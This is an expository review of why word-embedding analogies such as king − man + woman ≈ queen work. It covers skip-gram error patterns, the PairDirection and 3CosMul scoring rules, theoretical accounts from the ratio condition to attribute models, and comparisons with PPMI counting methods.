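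Mikolov and colleagues expected vectors with higher analogy scores to be more useful in certain applications, but Carlson and colleagues' results show that this link can be loose. Carlson and colleagues' vectors, trained on 220 billion words, scored lower than the 2014 vectors on both similarity lists (0.47 against 0.54 on WordSim-353 and 0.65 against 0.74 on MEN) and about the same on analogies. Yet a program that finds names in news articles did better with the newer vectors, scoring 86.2 against 84.5 on articles from 2023. Training on newer text gives vectors for words such as *covid*, which the old question sets don't contain.

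### What the wrong answers look like

In the first paper, Mikolov and colleagues printed thirty answers from a skip-gram model, and estimated that about 60% of them would count as correct under the exact-match rule. Some of the mistakes are instructive:

| Example pair | Third word | Skip-gram's answer | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| copper, Cu | uranium | plutonium | U |
| Berlusconi, Silvio | Putin | Medvedev | Vladimir |
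| Microsoft, Ballmer | Google | Yahoo | a Google executive |
| Microsoft, Ballmer | IBM | McNealy | an IBM executive |
| Japan, sushi | France | tapas | a French dish |
| big, bigger | small | larger | smaller |

*Plutonium*, *Medvedev* and *Yahoo* are the same kind of mistake as *Mosul*. Each is closely related to the third word, and its similarity to that word outweighs everything else. In the other three mistakes, the answer seems instead to be too similar to the second word of the example pair. *Larger* is nearly a synonym of *bigger*. Scott McNealy was a technology executive like Steve Ballmer, but he ran Sun Microsystems. Tapas are small dishes like sushi, but from Spain.

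Levy and Goldberg also found that the same word could be the wrong answer to many questions of the same type. With their skip-gram vectors, *Fresno* was the wrong answer to 82 questions about cities and states, apparently because its vector was close to the vector of a typical place name. They counted a mistake as a default error if the same wrong answer came up at least ten times for one relation, and these made up 39% of all errors. When the model made mistakes on questions about verbs, it usually gave the right verb in the wrong form. This was more than ten times as common as giving the right form of the wrong verb.

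### Correct answers without parallel offsets

Skip-gram is trained without labels for capital cities or past tenses, and the right answer is one word among hundreds of thousands. A score of 60% therefore shows that the vectors contain information about these relations and that simple arithmetic can recover it. A correct answer doesn't require woman − man and queen − king to be almost the same vector, so the score doesn't show that they are.

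Take some invented cosines between vectors of length 1. *Man* and *woman* have a cosine of 0.70, and so do *king* and *queen*. The cosine is 0.40 between *man* and *king* and between *woman* and *queen*, and 0.25 between *man* and *queen* and between *woman* and *king*. Under 3CosAdd, *queen* scores

0.70 − 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.85

A rival such as *prince*, with cosines of 0.70 to *king*, 0.35 to *man* and 0.30 to *woman*, scores 0.65, so *queen* wins comfortably. But the same cosines also fix the angle between the two offsets. Their dot product is

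(woman − man) · (queen − king) = 0.40 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.30

The squared length of each offset is 2 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.60, so the cosine between the offsets is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The offsets are 60 degrees apart, but the answer is still counted as correct.

A rule that tests the direction of the offset exists. Levy and Goldberg call it PairDirection, and it picks the word x with the largest

cos(x − b, a* − a)

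If the two offsets pointed in exactly the same direction, the right answer would score 1, the highest possible score. When Levy and Goldberg ran this rule on the same skip-gram vectors, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 14.5% on the Google set and from 54.0% to 9.3% on MSR. On about 85% of the Google questions, then, a wrong answer's offset was closer in direction to the example pair's offset than the right answer's was. They explain that the rule ignores how far a candidate is from b, so a question about *king* is likely to return female words unrelated to royalty.

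The direction of an offset still carries information. Levy and Goldberg also used a set from a 2012 competition, SemEval, in which the task is to rank given word pairs by how well they fit each of 79 relations, such as how well *wife* and *ring* fit the pattern of *king* and *crown* or *police* and *badge*. The words in each pair are already related, so a distant word can't score highest just because its offset happens to point the right way. PairDirection, which compares only the directions of offsets, scored 44.8% on this set, and 3CosAdd scored 38.5%. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had also used PairDirection on this set, and 3CosAdd on their grammar questions.

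Mikolov and colleagues' own results also suggest that the offsets for one relation vary from pair to pair. When they averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, the accuracy of their best models rose by about ten percentage points. Averaging would have changed nothing if the offsets had been identical. The gain makes sense if each offset combines a part shared by the whole relation with a part specific to its pair, and averaging reduces the specific part.

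## Mathematical explanations of analogy directions

Skip-gram's objective rewards high scores for words that occur together and low scores for random pairs. No term in it makes woman − man parallel to queen − king, so the rough match between the two offsets must come from the statistics of text and the way training compresses them. Skip-gram's simple linear design can't be the whole cause, because Mikolov and colleagues point out that recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also became much better at analogies as their training text grew.

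### Adding vectors multiplies contexts

The earliest account, from 2013, concerns addition alone. Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the sum of two skip-gram vectors often lies close to the vector of a word or phrase that combines the two meanings. These are the closest tokens to four sums:

| Sum | Closest tokens, nearest first |
|---|---|
| Czech + currency | koruna, Check crown, Polish zolty, CTK |
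| Vietnam + capital | Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City, Viet Nam, Vietnamese |
| Russian + river | Moscow, Volga River, upriver, Russia |
| French + actress | Juliette Binoche, Vanessa Paradis, Charlotte Gainsbourg, Cecile De |

One explanation uses the softmax, in which a context word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. A context word's score with the sum of two input vectors is the sum of its scores with each vector. Since e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b, adding two input vectors multiplies their predicted context distributions.

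Suppose that the only context words are *Volga*, *vodka* and *Thames*. The model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 near *Russian*, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 near *river*. The products are 0.16, 0.05 and 0.05, or 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 when rescaled to sum to 1. *Volga* has the highest probability because it is the only one likely near both words. Mikolov and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. If the phrase *Volga River* often appears in the same sentences as *Russian* and *river*, its vector should lie near the sum of the vectors for those two words.

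### The ratio condition

Subtracting a vector divides by its context distribution. The vector king − man + woman therefore gives each context word c a probability proportional to p(c | king) × p(c | woman) / p(c | man). This agrees with the context distribution of *queen* if, for every c,

p(c | queen) / p(c | king) = p(c | woman) / p(c | man)

Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues, who designed GloVe, proposed in 2014 that analogies work because of this condition. The condition is plausible for gender. On both sides, neutral words such as *walks* and *food* should have a ratio near 1, *he* and *Henry* a ratio below 1, and *she* and *Elizabeth* a ratio above 1.

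The logarithm of the left side is PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c), because the overall frequency of c cancels. The condition therefore makes the rows of the PMI table form a parallelogram. Here are invented rows for four words and three context words:

| | throne | her | bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| king | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| queen | 3 | 1 | 0 |

*Her* is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely near *woman* as near *man*, and the same ratio holds for *queen* and *king*. The other two context words are equally likely near both words in each pair. The offsets woman − man and queen − king both equal (0, 2, 0), so king − man + woman = (3, 1, 0), which is the row for *queen*.

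Trained vectors have far fewer entries than PMI rows, but a linear map (one that only multiplies by constants and adds) keeps parallelograms intact. For example, one such map turns a row (x, y, z) into the two numbers (0.5x + 0.5y, x − y + z). It sends *man* to (−0.5, 1), *woman* to (0.5, −1), *king* to (1, 4) and *queen* to (2, 2). The offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are still equal, both (1, −2).

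Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that the ratio condition and the parallelogram are equivalent for skip-gram with negative sampling, provided that every score equals its optimum of PMI minus ln k. If the ratio condition holds, king − man + woman − queen has a dot product of 0 with every output vector. The ln k terms cancel because two of the vectors are added and two are subtracted. If the output vectors span the space, only the zero vector has a dot product of 0 with all of them, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

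Real counts never satisfy the condition exactly. Suppose *queen* has a PMI of 2 with *throne* instead of 3, because some of its occurrences are about bees, chess or a rock band. Its row is then (2, 1, 0), and the offset queen − king becomes (−1, 2, 0), which is 27 degrees away from woman − man. After the map to two numbers, the angle is 17 degrees, though a different map could have increased it. Both before and after the map, *queen* is still the closest of the four words to king − man + woman, so the analogy question would be answered correctly.

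The ratio condition is an incomplete explanation because it only restates the parallelogram in terms of counts. It doesn't explain why language should satisfy the condition, or why the pattern still appears in 300-dimensional vectors, which can't reproduce the PMI table accurately. Theories over the next few years mostly tried to answer the second question.

### Text as a random walk

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) starts from a simple model of how people write text. The topic is a point on a sphere in d dimensions that drifts slowly as the text goes on. Every word has a fixed vector, and the probability of writing a word is proportional to e raised to the dot product of its vector with the current topic. Neighbouring words share almost the same topic, so words with similar vectors tend to occur together.

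The strong assumption is that the word vectors, whatever their lengths, point evenly in all directions. The sum over the vocabulary that turns scores into probabilities is then nearly the same number, Z, for almost every topic. This makes it possible to average over all topics, which gives

ln p(w) ≈ |v|² / 2d − ln Z

ln p(w, w′) ≈ |v + v′|² / 2d − 2 ln Z

where v and v′ are the vectors of the words w and w′. Subtracting the logarithms of the two single-word probabilities from that of the pair leaves PMI(w, w′) ≈ v · v′ / d. Levy and Goldberg had reached a similar formula only by allowing as many dimensions as necessary. In the random-walk model it holds for short vectors, and it needs them to be short, because the words can spread evenly only if they far outnumber the dimensions.

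Arora and colleagues then had to explain why analogies work despite large errors in the dot products, a problem that earlier explanations had not addressed. In their own trained vectors, the dot products differed from the PMI values by 17% on average, weighted by frequency. Answering an analogy question involves six dot products, and the gap between the best and second-best candidates is usually small, so errors of this size are large enough to ruin the answers.

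Their explanation treats the offset as the solution of a regression. They assume that the ratio condition holds for a relation up to random noise, which may be large. Each word in the vocabulary then gives one noisy equation for the offset woman − man. There are tens of thousands of equations and only a few hundred unknowns, so the errors largely average out. They prove that this multiplies the relative error by about √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of words. With 300 dimensions and their vocabulary of 68,430 words, the error is reduced by a factor of about 15.

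This also offers a reason why vectors with fewer dimensions do better on analogies than those with more. Arora and colleagues reject the usual explanation that smaller models generalise better. Training doesn't involve analogies, so they see no reason why a smaller model should generalise to analogies in particular.

They tested the assumptions on 3 billion words of Wikipedia. For 1,000 random topics, the sum Z was mostly within 10% of its average. As the first formula predicts, squared vector length increased with the logarithm of word frequency, with a correlation of 0.75. Vectors trained with an objective derived from the model answered 84% of the semantic questions and 61% of the syntactic ones in the Google set, compared with 73% and 68% for skip-gram.

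The assumption about directions holds less well for skip-gram. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that the input vectors lie in a narrow cone pointing away from the output vectors. The model that makes this assumption also uses the same vector for a word in both roles. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, note that this would require a PMI matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and that PMI matrices from typical corpora do have them.

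Arora and colleagues anticipated some of this and showed that their argument needs only two weaker properties, that Z is nearly constant and that there is no direction in which the vectors barely vary. They still assume the ratio condition, so their argument, if it succeeds, explains how parallel offsets are preserved under compression but not why they exist in the full table.

### Paraphrases and word frequency

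Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, objected that in the random-walk model, the word vectors must exist before the text. They made no assumptions about geometry and asked when vector addition is the right way to combine words. They call a word a paraphrase of a set of words if context words appear around it with the same probabilities as around the whole set. For example, *king* might be a paraphrase of {*man*, *royal*}.

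Skip-gram treats the context words around a centre word as independent of one another. From this assumption and Bayes' rule, they derive the context distribution of a pair of words:

p(c | Russian, river) is proportional to p(c | Russian) × p(c | river) / p(c)

Vector addition gives the same product but omits the division by p(c), the overall frequency of the context word. In the three-word example, suppose that *Volga* makes up 10% of the text and the other two words 45% each. Dividing by these frequencies raises the probability of *Volga* from 62% to 88%. A common word such as *vodka* is likely near both *Russian* and *river* partly because it is likely everywhere, and without the division, the product counts its overall frequency twice.

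In general, combining skip-gram vectors correctly therefore requires solving a system of non-linear equations for the vector whose average predicted context matches that of the set. If all words are equally frequent, the division has no effect and the solution is the sum of the vectors.

Analogies then follow by algebra. Let R be whatever distinguishes *man* from *woman*, so that *man* paraphrases {*woman*, R} and *king* paraphrases {*queen*, R}. Then man = woman + R and king = queen + R, and subtracting one equation from the other gives queen = king − man + woman. Because R cancels, it doesn't have to correspond to an actual word.

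The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that all words are equally frequent. Gittens and colleagues say this is unrealistic, because real word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few words are extremely common and most are rare. They offer only indirect evidence that Mikolov and colleagues found vector addition more accurate after thinning out the frequent words.

For negative sampling, though, the assumption may be unnecessary, because the scores approach PMI, which already includes division by p(c). If the independence assumption holds, which remains in doubt, the PMI row of a pair of words differs from the sum of the two words' rows only by a constant.

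### Distances between the four words

The ratio condition involves every context word in the vocabulary. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked for an equivalent condition that involves only the four words in the analogy. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + ln p(x, y)

If *coffee* and *cup* co-occur in 100 of a million pairs and have a PMI of 3.91, their csPMI is 3.91 − 9.21 = −5.30.

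Their result needs several assumptions. The scores must equal their optimum exactly. Each word's output vector must be its input vector times a factor λ, the same for all words. And every word must have the same probability, ρ, of occurring near itself. Since output vectors are scaled input vectors, the squared distance between two words can be written in terms of three scores, those of x with itself, y with itself and x with y. Replacing the scores with PMI values gives

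λ |x − y|² = 2 ln ρ − csPMI(x, y)

so the distance between two words depends only on their csPMI. In a parallelogram, opposite sides have equal lengths. The pair *man* and *woman* must therefore have the same csPMI as *king* and *queen*, and *man* and *king* the same as *woman* and *queen*.

Equal opposite sides don't guarantee a parallelogram, however. Allen and Hospedales pointed out that in more than two dimensions the four points need not lie in one plane. The later version of the theorem adds that requirement, but it still allows quadrilaterals in which two opposite sides cross. For example, if *man* is at (0, 0), *woman* at (3, 1), *king* at (1, 1) and *queen* at (4, 0), opposite sides are equal, yet the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart. Parallel offsets imply equal csPMI values, but the reverse needs a further condition to rule out crossed quadrilaterals.

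As a test, Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated the csPMI of the word pairs in the Google analogy set, using counts from Wikipedia. If the theorem is a good guide, relations whose pairs have nearly equal values should be the easiest. These are six of the 14 relations:

| Relation | Median co-occurrences per pair | Variance of csPMI | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95.4% |
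| Past tense | 444 | 1.02 | 65.1% |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | 1.16 | 87.2% |
| Cities and states | 4,483 | 2.98 | 74.4% |
| Opposites | 49 | 3.00 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.01 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 relations, the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70. Differences in pair frequency could produce much of this correlation without the mechanism the theorem describes. The median country-currency pair co-occurs only 19 times, so csPMI is noisy for these pairs, and training also fits rare pairs less accurately. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the poor score on currencies to this low frequency. The more direct test compares csPMI with squared distance for random word pairs. The correlation was about 0.50, so csPMI accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in distance.

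The assumptions also imply that λ|y|² = −ln p(y) plus a constant, which means that rare words have long vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to explain why addition favours the rarer of two words, so that the sum of *the* and *apple* is closer to *apple*. The random-walk model implies the opposite, that frequent words have long vectors, so at most one of them can be right about skip-gram. The correlation of 0.75 that Arora and colleagues measured doesn't settle this, because their vectors came from their own objective, which has the link between length and frequency built in.

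The assumption that output vectors are scaled copies of input vectors is the hardest to defend. If it were true, both tables would give the same nearest neighbours. Mitra and colleagues instead found universities near *yale* in one table and *alumni* and *faculty* in the other. The input vectors that Mimno and Thompson examined even pointed away from the output vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealised but argue that they needn't hold exactly to be useful as an explanation.

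### Windows that contain two of the words

Allen and Hospedales extended the idea of a paraphrase from single words to pairs. They compare the text windows that contain both *king* and *woman* with those that contain both *man* and *queen*. If the other words in the two kinds of window have the same distribution, the two pairs paraphrase each other. For every context word c,

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + paraphrase error + dependence error

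The paraphrase error is ln [p(c | man, queen) / p(c | king, woman)], which is 0 if the two pairs are perfect paraphrases. The dependence error comes from words that occur together more or less often than they would by chance. It is 0 if *king* and *woman* depend on each other in the same way as *man* and *queen* do, both overall and near c.

This equation is exact for any four words whose probabilities are all above zero, because the error terms are defined as whatever is left over. It is useful because it divides that remainder into interpretable parts. The shift ln k cancels because each side has two words. In a plain sum such as man + royal = king, one ln k is left over as an extra error.

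To move from the PMI table to trained vectors, Allen and Hospedales assume that compression approximately preserves sums of rows. They don't prove this for word2vec, whose compression is non-linear. They also warn that rows can differ even when their short vectors match. In the two-number map used above, a row of (4, 0, −2) for *queen* would become (2, 2), as (3, 1, 0) does, although the two rows differ for all three context words.

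Their definition of an analogy is close to what they want to prove. They take "man is to king as woman is to queen" to mean that adding and removing the same context words turns *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*. Those context words can be one of the two pairs, which reduces the definition to the paraphrase condition. The proof therefore depends on whether real analogies are paraphrases in this sense. Allen and Hospedales offer one example, from a small sample of Wikipedia, in which the total error was smallest for *queen*.

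In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) checked this for many relations, using the same 100-million-character sample and the BATS analogy set. To bring skip-gram training as close as possible to factorising PMI, they used one negative sample, 500 dimensions and no subsampling of frequent words. The assumption about compression held reasonably well. The linearly compressed PMI rows correlated with the trained vectors at 0.64 on average, and at 0.83 for *king*.

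The paraphrases did much worse. The theory requires word pairs such as *king* and *woman* to occur together, but only 16% of them did so within a window of five words, and the paraphrase error is undefined for the rest. Yet vectors trained with the same window on the same text solved analogies about as well as expected.

For the pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked the true partner against all 100 million pairs that the 10,000 most frequent words can form. If analogies worked because the paraphrase error was small, {*man*, *queen*} should be among the pairs closest to {*king*, *woman*}. Instead, the average rank of the true partner was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus and window large enough for all the probabilities to be well defined, and a much larger corpus would fill many of the gaps. But that can't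 explain how the vectors learned the analogies from a text that still had those gaps.

### Words as lists of attributes

None of the four theories explains why texts satisfy the ratio condition. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation based on psychology experiments in which people describe words by listing their features. Their model represents a word as a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female and noun. Each attribute is +1 or −1 and independently affects which words occur together.

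In the simplest version, each attribute is +1 as often as −1. The number of times two words co-occur, divided by the number expected by chance, is a product with one factor per attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they disagree, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the attribute affects which words occur together. For example, s might be 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender. *King* and *queen* agree on royalty and disagree on gender, so they co-occur 1.64 × 0.75 = 1.23 times as often as expected by chance. *King* and *woman* disagree on both, which gives 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27.

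The ratio condition follows because *man* and *woman* differ in only one attribute, so the factors for all the others cancel from p(c | woman) / p(c | man). The remaining ratio depends only on whether the context word c is male or female, and p(c | queen) / p(c | king) reduces to the same ratio.

#### Why the logarithm gives exact parallelograms

A logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term per attribute. In the symmetric case, each term is a constant plus γ if the two words agree and minus γ if they disagree, where

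γ = ½ ln [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

For royalty γ is 0.758, and for gender it is 0.255. The whole PMI table, however many words it covers, therefore consists of a constant and one pattern per attribute. Vectors can reproduce each pattern with a single number per word, √γ for words that have the attribute and −√γ for words that don't:

| | royalty | gender |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.87 | −0.51 |
| woman | −0.87 | 0.51 |
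| king | 0.87 | −0.51 |
| queen | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Both offsets equal (0, 1.01), so the parallelogram is exact. With fewer dimensions than attributes, the vectors can't capture every distinction between words. For example, if only the royalty column fits, *king* and *queen* are the same point. With at least as many dimensions as attributes, every analogy in the model is exact, however strong or weak each attribute is. Korchinski and colleagues simulated eight attributes, which give 256 words, and got 100% accuracy with eight or more dimensions.

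#### Why raw ratios do worse

A method could also fit the raw ratios, without the logarithm. For two attributes the ratio is (1 + s₁a)(1 + s₂b), where a and b are +1 if the words agree on that attribute and −1 if they don't. Multiplied out, it is 1 + s₁a + s₂b + s₁s₂ab. The last term is a new pattern, the product of the two attributes. It is positive for *man* and *queen* and negative for *woman* and *king*. With the strengths from the example, the vectors become:

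| | constant | royalty | gender | royalty × gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first three columns, the four words form an exact parallelogram. In the fourth, woman − man is −0.8 but queen − king is +0.8, which lowers the cosine between the full offsets to 0.22. The sum king − man + woman is then 1.6 away from *queen* and 1.28 away from *king*, so the answer would be *king* if the question words were not excluded.

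With more attributes, there are products of two, three or more of them. When all the strengths are small and nearly equal, each attribute has a stronger pattern than any product, so a well-chosen vector dimension includes every attribute and no products. If the strengths vary too much, no dimension does this. For example, attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product pattern of strength 0.72, so any dimension large enough to include an attribute of strength 0.1 also includes that product.

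Counts from Wikipedia gave the same result. Korchinski and colleagues built vectors for 10,000 words from both kinds of table and tested them on the Google analogy set. The logarithmic table always did better, and its accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions. They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm so that empty cells would have finite values. The logarithm works poorly without a correction like this, and plain PMI scored only 8.4% in tests by Karkada and colleagues.

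Skip-gram's effective target, the table M* that Karkada and colleagues derived, lies somewhere in between. It equals 2 tanh(PMI / 2), which flattens large values. Suppose the context word *Elizabeth* has a PMI of 0 with *man*, 2 with *woman*, 2 with *king* and 4 with *queen*. The offsets woman − man and queen − king are then both 2 in PMI, but 1.52 and 0.40 in M*, and 6.4 and 47 in raw ratios. The attribute model therefore predicts that skip-gram's offsets are nearly parallel where associations are moderate and distorted where they are strong.

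#### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

Real text is less regular than this model, so Korchinski and colleagues spend much of the paper altering the model to see which results still hold. They first add random noise to every cell of the logarithmic table. The strength of an attribute's pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, while the strongest pattern from pure noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 words. The gender pattern from the example then has a strength of about 1,050, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces nothing stronger than about 130, so the attributes still take up the first dimensions. Once the attributes are included, however, every further dimension fits noise, so using too many dimensions does harm.

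The model also assumes that every combination of attributes is a word, which is false. But the analogies remain excellent even after most of the words are deleted at random. In a test with 12 attributes, keeping 15% of the words left about 600 words and removed more than 97% of the table of word pairs. This works because the attribute patterns depend on averages over many words, and 600 words are enough to estimate 12 averages.

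Deleting pairs has even less effect. Removing every entry that pairs two words differing only in gender, such as *king* with *queen*, takes one cell per word from the table, a tiny share of the whole. *King* and *queen* still differ in how they occur with thousands of other gendered words. Korchinski and colleagues use this to explain why analogies survive in real corpora after researchers remove such pairs.

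Most words have no gender or royalty, so an appendix adds a neutral value, 0. The pattern that separates +1 from −1 keeps its strength, and a weak new pattern separates neutral words from the rest.

#### Their objection to the earlier theories, and their own limits

Korchinski and colleagues also criticise the random-walk model's assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. If they were, all d patterns in the PMI table would be equally strong, but on Wikipedia the strengths vary widely. The strongest patterns also have recognisable meanings that correlate with analogy relations, which the researchers find hard to reconcile with a space whose geometry is unrelated to those relations.

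This is stronger evidence against the strict version of the random-walk model than against the weak one. Arora and colleagues had measured the spread of their vectors and found that the weakest direction was about a third as large as the typical one, which makes its pattern about a tenth as strong. They counted this as support, because their noise argument only requires that no direction be vanishingly small. The vectors are not perfectly symmetric, but errors may still average out.

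Korchinski and colleagues name two limits of the attribute model. A word such as *bank* has several senses with different attributes, and its counts mix them. Attributes can also form hierarchies, which conflicts with the assumption that they act independently. For example, a distinction between breeds makes sense for dogs but not for verbs. A further limit is that the ratio condition is built into the model. The model explains parallel offsets by independent attributes, but whether real words have such attributes is an empirical question. The model agrees with Wikipedia data on several separate points, which is some evidence that they do, approximately.

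Under a topic model, taking the logarithm makes the table of ratios more complex instead of simpler. Freyaldenhoven proves that the table of raw ratios, minus 1, has exactly one pattern fewer than there are topics, while the logarithm of the ratios generally has as many patterns as there are words. This is because topics in a mixture add their probabilities, whereas independent attributes multiply them, and a logarithm simplifies only multiplication. These results concern similarity, not offsets. For analogies, the Wikipedia comparison favours the attribute model.

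### A shared signal amid noise

In the exact theories, every word pair in a relation has the same offset, but real offsets differ a good deal. To study how they differ, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs for a relation such as the one between *went* and *going*, and computed the dot products between the pairs' offsets in their simplified word2vec model. The table of dot products would have a single pattern if the offsets were identical, and many patterns of comparable strength if they were unrelated.

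Researchers found one strong pattern and many weak ones in the offsets between paired words. The weak ones had almost exactly the distribution that mathematicians have derived for tables of random numbers. This held for different relations and different vector lengths. Each offset therefore looks like the average vector for the relation plus a random vector. A handful of the model's strongest patterns supply most of the average vector, and for verb tenses many of these patterns relate to history or change over time.

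If the shared part of the offsets has a squared length of 1 and the random part adds 0.01 per dimension, two offsets have a cosine of about 0.67 in 50 dimensions and 0.33 in 200. Averaging ten offsets cuts the random part of the squared length to a tenth, which raises the cosine with a new offset in 200 dimensions from 0.33 to 0.53. This fits the gain of about ten percentage points that Mikolov and colleagues got by averaging ten example pairs.

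The calculation also shows how extra dimensions can hurt if they add noise but no signal. Karkada and colleagues measured the strength of the shared pattern relative to the average pattern as they increased the number of dimensions. This ratio rose while the added dimensions captured the few patterns that carry the relation, then fell as they captured unrelated ones. Because their model learns its patterns one at a time, strongest first, the same rise and fall happens during the training of a single large model. Relations whose shared signal reached a higher peak also had higher analogy scores.

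This is an observation about trained vectors, not a theorem, and 30 offsets are few for a theory that describes very large random tables. The good fit surprised Karkada and colleagues.

Accuracy on analogy questions often doesn't fall as dimensions are added, even when the vector sums land further from the correct answers. Extra dimensions leave more room between words, so fewer wrong answers are close by. For example, the sum Japan + Paris − France moves further from *Tokyo*, but *Tokyo* remains the nearest word, so the question still counts as correct.

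## Comparisons with counting methods, altered texts and later language models

The theories of analogy hold that parallel offsets originate in the statistics of text and that training preserves them. If so, experiments should show that a method that only counts words recovers the same relations from the same text. Deleting the sentences that state a relation should have a limited effect on its offsets, because thousands of other contexts also reflect the relation. Networks built quite differently from skip-gram should show offsets too.

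### Counting and predicting on the same text

Levy and Goldberg compared the two approaches in 2014, in the experiment that produced the *Mosul* example. Both methods used the same Wikipedia text and vocabulary, and a window of two words on each side. Skip-gram compressed the text into 600 numbers per word, while the counting method used each word's uncompressed row in a PPMI table as its vector. The table had about 758,000 columns, one for each context word in each of the four window positions. Nearly all the entries were 0. The median word had 415 non-zero entries, although *and* had 474,234.

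The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two analogy sets, and the accuracy on the SemEval set:

| Question set | Scoring rule | Skip-gram | PPMI rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3CosAdd | 62.7 | 45.1 |
| Google | 3CosMul | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| MSR | 3CosAdd | 54.0 | 29.0 |
| MSR | 3CosMul | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| SemEval | 3CosAdd | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| SemEval | PairDirection | 44.8 | 45.2 |

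With 3CosAdd, skip-gram led the PPMI vectors by 18 points on the Google set and 25 on MSR. 3CosMul raised skip-gram's scores by four or five points and the PPMI scores by 23 and 28 points. The vectors were the same under both rules, so the counts already contained the information, but 3CosAdd extracted it poorly. Levy and Goldberg explain that different columns of a sparse vector carry different aspects of a word, such as royalty and gender, so one aspect can easily outweigh another in a sum.

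The two methods also mostly solved the same questions. On the Google set, both were right on 57.1% of the questions, compared with about 45.5% expected if their successes were unrelated. Only skip-gram was right on another 9.6%, and only PPMI on 11.1%, so choosing the right method for each question would have scored 77.8%.

The differences between relations are larger than the totals suggest. These are the 3CosMul scores for ten of the 14 relations in the Google set:

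| Relation | Skip-gram | PPMI rows |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 77.6% | 92.7% |
| Capitals of well-known countries | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Cities and states | 57.0% | 64.7% |
| Superlatives | 56.7% | 63.5% |
| Currencies | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Opposites | 37.1% | 28.9% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 24.3% | 14.0% |
| Plural verbs | 71.2% | 55.8% |
| Male and female | 76.5% | 60.1% |
| Past tense | 65.8% | 48.9% |

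Counting did better on geography, and skip-gram did better on verbs and gender. Some of the counting method's mistakes on verbs came from very common words. With the PPMI rows, *who* was the wrong answer to 138 past-tense questions, and *who* and *and* together made up 23.4% of the mistakes on that relation. Skip-gram never repeated either word as a wrong answer to those questions.

The columns of a PPMI matrix are words, so people can read its rows, unlike compressed vectors. Multiplying two rows column by column keeps only the contexts that both words share. For *yen* and *ruble*, the strongest shared contexts include *devalue*, *banknote* and *pegged*. For *Berlin* and *Canberra*, they include *embassy* and *meetups*. For *woman* and *queen*, the list starts with the names of obscure queens, because PMI favours rare words, but sorting the shared contexts by frequency brings up *she*, *her*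 and many common female names. The gender relation therefore rests on many ordinary contexts. Levy and Goldberg chose these pairs by hand as illustrations.

They concluded that skip-gram doesn't discover new patterns but preserves those already in the counts remarkably well. Levy and colleagues pointed out a year later that the comparison was not quite fair on the grammar questions, because the PPMI table recorded the position of each context word and skip-gram ignores position. Position helps with grammar, since *will* often comes just before *walk* but not just before *walking*.

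### Similarity and analogy scores without position

Levy and Goldberg's factorisation paper, also from 2014, used the same Wikipedia text but gave neither method any information about position. It tested three kinds of vectors. One was skip-gram with 1,000 numbers per word. Another was the shifted PPMI table, which subtracts ln k from each PMI value before setting negative results to 0. The last came from compressing that table to 1,000 numbers per word by singular value decomposition. Each method ran with k set to 1, 5 and 15, and the table gives its best score on each test, with 3CosMul for the analogies:

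| Vectors | WordSim-353 | MEN | Google | MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.666 | 0.716 | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| Shifted PPMI | 0.687 | 0.721 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| Compressed shifted PPMI | 0.691 | 0.735 | 56.7% | 44.8% |

The counting methods scored slightly higher than skip-gram on the similarity lists, but the margins were too small to mean much. On the MSR grammar questions, skip-gram led by 16 points. The plain PPMI table (k = 1) scored 44.5% on these questions, compared with 56.8% for the version with positions, so most of the earlier tie came from the positions. On the Google set, the positions made a difference of only about three points.

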